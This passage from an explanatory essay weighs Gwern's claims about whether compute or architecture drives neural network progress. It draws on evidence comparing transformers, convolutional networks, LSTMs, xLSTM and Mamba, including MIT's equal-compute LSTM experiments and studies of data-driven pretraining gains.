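Medical imaging shows a different pattern. In *nnFoundation*, Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of network on 3D scans such as CT and MRI. In preliminary tests, enlarging the transformer from 205 million to 674 million parameters improved it substantially, but enlarging the convolutional network from 102 million to 696 million brought no consistent benefit. They therefore chose the small convolutional network and the large transformer for the final training, which took about 500 GPU-hours for the former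 and 12,500 for the latter. Despite using less GPU time, the convolutional network was better at outlining organs and tumors. The transformer was better at classifying scans, finding similar ones and providing the input for written reports.

The final models were trained with such different amounts of compute that comparing them can't show which architecture is better at equal compute. The preliminary tests are more informative, and they suggest that the benefit of size depends on the architecture. Harsy and colleagues concluded that large-scale training increases the differences between architectures instead of removing them. But their division of labor may not hold everywhere. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), a convolutional network consistently beat a transformer at classifying chest X-rays of adults.

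The image experiments support a modest version of Gwern's suggestion. Attention isn't the only design that scales, and well-tuned alternatives can match it on photographs. The experiments don't show that the choice of design stops mattering at scale. None of them tests a recurrent network, so they give little evidence for or against his remark about RNNs.

### Similar views inside the laboratories

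Gwern thought OpenAI had bet on scaling because a few people there, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, believed in it more firmly than researchers elsewhere. Sutskever, a co-founder, said in 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." In another remark that Gwern quotes, Sutskever said that all the ideas had already been there, but the field had lacked data, compute and the conviction that the ideas would work.

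Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" while at OpenAI. As he explained it to Dwarkesh Patel, the hypothesis is that clever new methods matter much less than a few basics, such as raw compute, the quantity and quality of the data, and an objective that still works at large scale. But Amodei has a less favorable view of recurrent networks than Gwern does. He told Patel in 2023 that LSTMs have a structural weakness because they can't attend to the whole of a text, which keeps them from making full use of the compute.

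Sutskever, one of the best-known believers in scaling, now expects new ideas to matter more. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, partly because models still generalize much worse than people do. This doesn't contradict what he said in 2019, since a recipe can work very well for years and then bring smaller returns.

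### Gwern's later assessments

In a note added to the 2022 follow-up, Gwern says that MLPs could still plausibly replace attention, but that they "have remained distinctly inferior" and nobody uses them that way in practice.

In the 2024 interview, Branwen asked how algorithms could be so important when so many different image generators worked well with enough GPUs. Yet he also said that a small choice of architecture "can make a huge difference to the results". He reconciled the two by arguing that compute comes first because it lets researchers find the right architecture through trial and error. A researcher who can make only a few attempts will usually see a good idea fail and abandon it, while one with more compute can keep adjusting it until it works. He said that someone had published the idea behind ResNets as early as 1988, but at a scale too small to be useful.

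*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) is more cautious about scaling as a complete theory. Gwern calls the scaling view "broadly correct" but says that it doesn't explain everything, such as why language models need so much more data than people. He doubts that a better architecture is the missing piece, because researchers have looked for "architecture magic" and not found it. (His own proposal is to train very large networks in a different way, and he rates it "unlikely".)

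As part of this argument, he asks why the scaling laws of convolutional networks and transformers have such similar exponents. If the exponents are the same, the compute-equivalent gain between the two is constant. That supports the second claim for convolutional networks but doesn't establish the third, because the exponent for LSTMs could still be different.

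## Transformers and LSTMs compared at equal computation

Gwern had no scaling curve for LSTMs when he wrote that recurrent networks probably would have worked. The closest thing was a short comparison OpenAI had published four months before GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with the same 1,024-token context, and compared networks with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but were worse at predicting later ones. This fits the structural weakness that Dario Amodei, a co-author, later described to Patel.

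Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers and LSTMs with equal parameter counts rather than equal compute, so they didn't show how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer's performance. A group at MIT tried to measure that five years later.

### The MIT experiments

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach's group at MIT took a small transformer and undid well-known improvements one at a time, they found that none had made training even twice as efficient. For example, a newer way of marking word positions improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by a factor of 1.17.

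The combined gain from the improvements was even smaller than their separate gains suggest. Multiplying the separate gains from four of them predicts a factor of 3.55, but undoing all four at once lost a factor of only 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Testing parts one at a time can therefore overstate what each contributed.

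Small improvements couldn't add up to a gain close to 22,000-fold, so the researchers looked for changes whose benefit grows with compute. The main candidate was the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

The researchers trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. They used the same web text for both, with 40 tokens per parameter, and tuned the learning rates separately for each kind of model. The LSTMs had a single layer because a two-layer version did worse at every size. The researchers estimated that 1.9 of each loss came from the part of text that no model could predict. They subtracted this amount and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

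The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. By the formula for compute-equivalent gain, the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute grows in proportion to the transformer's compute raised to the power $0.093/0.067 - 1$, or about 0.39. Using ten times as much transformer compute therefore makes the ratio about 2.4 times larger.

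A transformer with components closer to those of 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. So the later refinements made transformers slightly better at every scale, while the switch from LSTMs changed how fast loss falls as computation increases.

### Extrapolating to 2017 and 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute that developers of notable models were using. At 2017 levels, the gap is a factor of about 77, close to the factor of 60 that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the transformer and somewhat above another group's estimate of 20 to 50. At the 2023 level of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, the gap is a factor of 352.

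The figure of 352 is for an older transformer, with compute divided between model size and data as Kaplan and colleagues advised. Switching to the division that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplies the gain by 3.7. The remaining improvements multiply it by another 2.6, mostly through mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Together, these gains make training about 3,360 times more efficient.

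Because the gains multiply, the natural way to divide credit among them is to use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\frac{\log_{10} 352}{\log_{10} 3{,}360} = \frac{2.55}{3.53} \approx 0.72$$

The switch to transformers therefore accounts for 72 percent of the gain on a log scale. Without it, the other changes would yield only about a 9.5-fold gain.

A single change of architecture can also look like years of steady algorithmic progress. Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM becomes ten times larger by 2025, someone who measures progress against the LSTM will report that algorithms improved tenfold after 2018.

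The weak point is how far the result is extrapolated. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about $10^{17}$ operations, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. Even the factor of 29 seems to lie slightly outside the measured range, since on the fitted curve the LSTM reaches that loss at about $8 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Ho, whose own estimate was at stake, wrote in a newsletter post for Epoch AI that the paper involves "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". He found the result suggestive, but noted that the way the gap grows could change at larger scales.

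The MIT group tested how much this matters by making the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller. If the curves still match the measurements at $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. The total also differs between versions of the paper. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives 6,930, and the commentaries by Epoch AI and Forethought quote larger figures from the first version. The finding that the gap grows is better supported than any particular number for 2023.

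### Was the LSTM good enough?

A poorly trained LSTM would exaggerate the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM settings from a 2017 study and admit that better ones could shrink the gap or change its slope. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have done little similar work on LSTMs. When training the LSTM, the group also sent error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, a common shortcut, while the transformer could learn from connections across all 128 tokens of each passage.

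An earlier experiment suggests that a better LSTM does help a lot. In *The Languini Kitchen*, Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023) took a transformer modeled on GPT-2 and replaced its attention with a modified LSTM. They removed the previous state from the calculations that control what the network keeps, so that software could process 16 tokens at once. They gave both networks equal time on the same type of GPU, from 6 to 96 hours.

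The transformer had the lower perplexity at every budget. It also used compute more efficiently, reaching a perplexity of 2.197 after $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, while the modified LSTM reached 2.215 after $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. (These values are small because perplexity was measured per byte of text.) But on these figures the LSTM needed only about twice as much compute to match the transformer, whereas the MIT curves imply a factor of around 30 for an LSTM with that budget. The two comparisons used different data and passage lengths, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the larger gap comes from using a plain one-layer LSTM.

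Studies also disagree about the slope. When Stanić and colleagues plotted perplexity against GPU time, the modified LSTM improved faster than the transformer, and they projected that it would catch up at about 50,000 hours. That projection is also an extrapolation, by a factor of about 500. Gundlach and colleagues also cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little difference in exponents across architectures. But Droppo and Elibol's 2021 study of acoustic models found that transformers improve faster than LSTMs.

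Equal exponents would make the gap constant, not remove it.

### Consequences for the three claims

The third claim, that architectures perform about equally at equal compute, is false for transformers and ordinary LSTMs. In small models the gap may be closer to a factor of 2 or to a factor of 30, but all of these experiments found a gap. It is measured in operations rather than hours, so the transformer's faster use of chips can't explain it.

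The first claim, that the transformer mainly made more compute usable, is consistent with a gap between transformers and LSTMs that grows with compute. If each increase in compute lowers a transformer's loss more than an LSTM's, developers have more reason to pay for it. Parallel training is a separate advantage that clearly mattered too. On an Nvidia RTX 3090, Stanić and colleagues' plain LSTM processed about 1,460 tokens per second, against 55,416 for a transformer of similar size. Much of that 38-fold difference probably came from slow software, since Pöppel and colleagues later brought an LSTM to within a factor of about 2 of a transformer's speed.

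The second claim is that older architectures would have reached the same results with more compute, and the main open question now is how much more. The MIT group found no sign that LSTMs level off at a higher loss than transformers, although its models were too small to test this well. The group's fitted curves indicate that the factor of 352 applies to the transformer's compute, so an LSTM would need about $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations to match a transformer that used $1.3 \times 10^{22}$. Forethought estimates that today's training runs use around $10^{26}$ operations, so a large laboratory could train such an LSTM now, years after the transformer reached the same result.

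If the same curves held all the way to $10^{26}$ operations, the scale of today's transformers, an LSTM would need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to match them, or about $10^{31}$ operations. That estimate deserves little weight, but it is far beyond any current computing budget.

Forethought's conclusion is more favorable to the scaling-first view. It argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at current scales that researchers could hardly miss the difference. On this view, growing compute makes good architectures easier to find, though somebody still has to try them.

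### Newer recurrent networks

The LSTM's poor results don't necessarily count against recurrence itself. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tests a redesigned network that still carries a running state from one token to the next but can be trained in parallel. Like a transformer, it alternates feedforward layers with layers that pass information between tokens.

They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens. The runs used between $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ and $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, so the largest exceeded the 2023 level, which the MIT group could only extrapolate to. The researchers also counted the operations in attention, which the $6ND$ rule leaves out. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute they tested.

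With 22 tokens per parameter, about the best ratio for a transformer, the exponents were almost equal, at 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for the xLSTM. These fits don't subtract the unpredictable part of the loss, so they aren't comparable with the MIT exponents. If anything, the transformer improves slightly faster, but the fits don't show the wide difference that the MIT group found for the old LSTM.

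In tests by Beck and colleagues, the best transformers and xLSTMs had about the same loss at the same size. The researchers suggest that the xLSTM leads at equal compute because it uses less compute to pass information between tokens, so the same total can train a larger network. This saving grows with the length of the text, and most of their runs used 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute, so their result partly reflects the use of long texts. They also work on the xLSTM themselves, and one of them co-invented the original LSTM. They measured only loss, not how well the models perform tasks.

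Danieli and colleagues at Apple trained 7-billion-parameter models, and their results support the same conclusion. Mamba2, a recurrent design with linear state updates, had a better perplexity (8.62) than the simplified LSTM and the transformer. All three models had similar sizes and used the same recommended ratio of data to parameters, so their compute was similar by the $6ND$ rule.

Lower perplexity didn't always mean better performance on tasks. With five examples in the prompt, the transformer got 61.5 percent right on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, and the simplified LSTM got 57.7 percent. But the simplified LSTM learned to tell perfectly whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones with only one recurrent layer, while a single attention layer got 53 percent right, barely better than guessing. Each architecture can have weaknesses that average loss on ordinary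 text doesn't reveal.

These results support Gwern's remark about RNNs more than the MIT experiments do, if "RNNs" includes designs that didn't exist in 2017. The newer networks kept recurrence but changed how the state works, and they borrowed much of the rest from transformers. The results are good evidence that attention isn't essential for low loss, but researchers had to improve the architecture as well as add compute before recurrent networks could compete.

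### Progress since the switch

Once developers had settled on transformers, further changes to the model seem to have mattered much less. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. They combined training recipes (the architecture, optimizer and other training settings) from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same period, then compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

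At $10^{19}$ operations, better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. The early data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 data came from a much larger part of the web, from which a trained classifier picked out useful text.

All the recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, are transformers, so the factor of 3.7 measures refinements to the transformer and leaves out the switch from LSTMs. This factor is compatible with the MIT result that the switch was a much bigger step than anything after it. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, reached a similar view from the published evidence, guessing that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10.

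Small experiments may understate the benefit of some of the later changes. The MIT group credited mixture-of-experts models with a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of these models grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ operations and the other a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$. The estimates differ, but if either is right, architecture still matters at scale among transformers too.

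Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, which is the first claim applied to the years after the transformer's invention. As training runs grow, weight updates can become unstable, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. Many innovations fix such problems without lowering the number of operations a model needs, so a comparison at equal compute doesn't measure their benefit.

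Byrnes describes how this work can fail to show up in the statistics. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them cuts the usable share of their capacity from 60 to 40 percent. If its engineers restore that share to 60 percent, an outsider sees only that the company has more compute. Patel and Han's explanation is plausible for the same reason, but their experiment can't confirm it because they trained only small models, which don't run into these limits.
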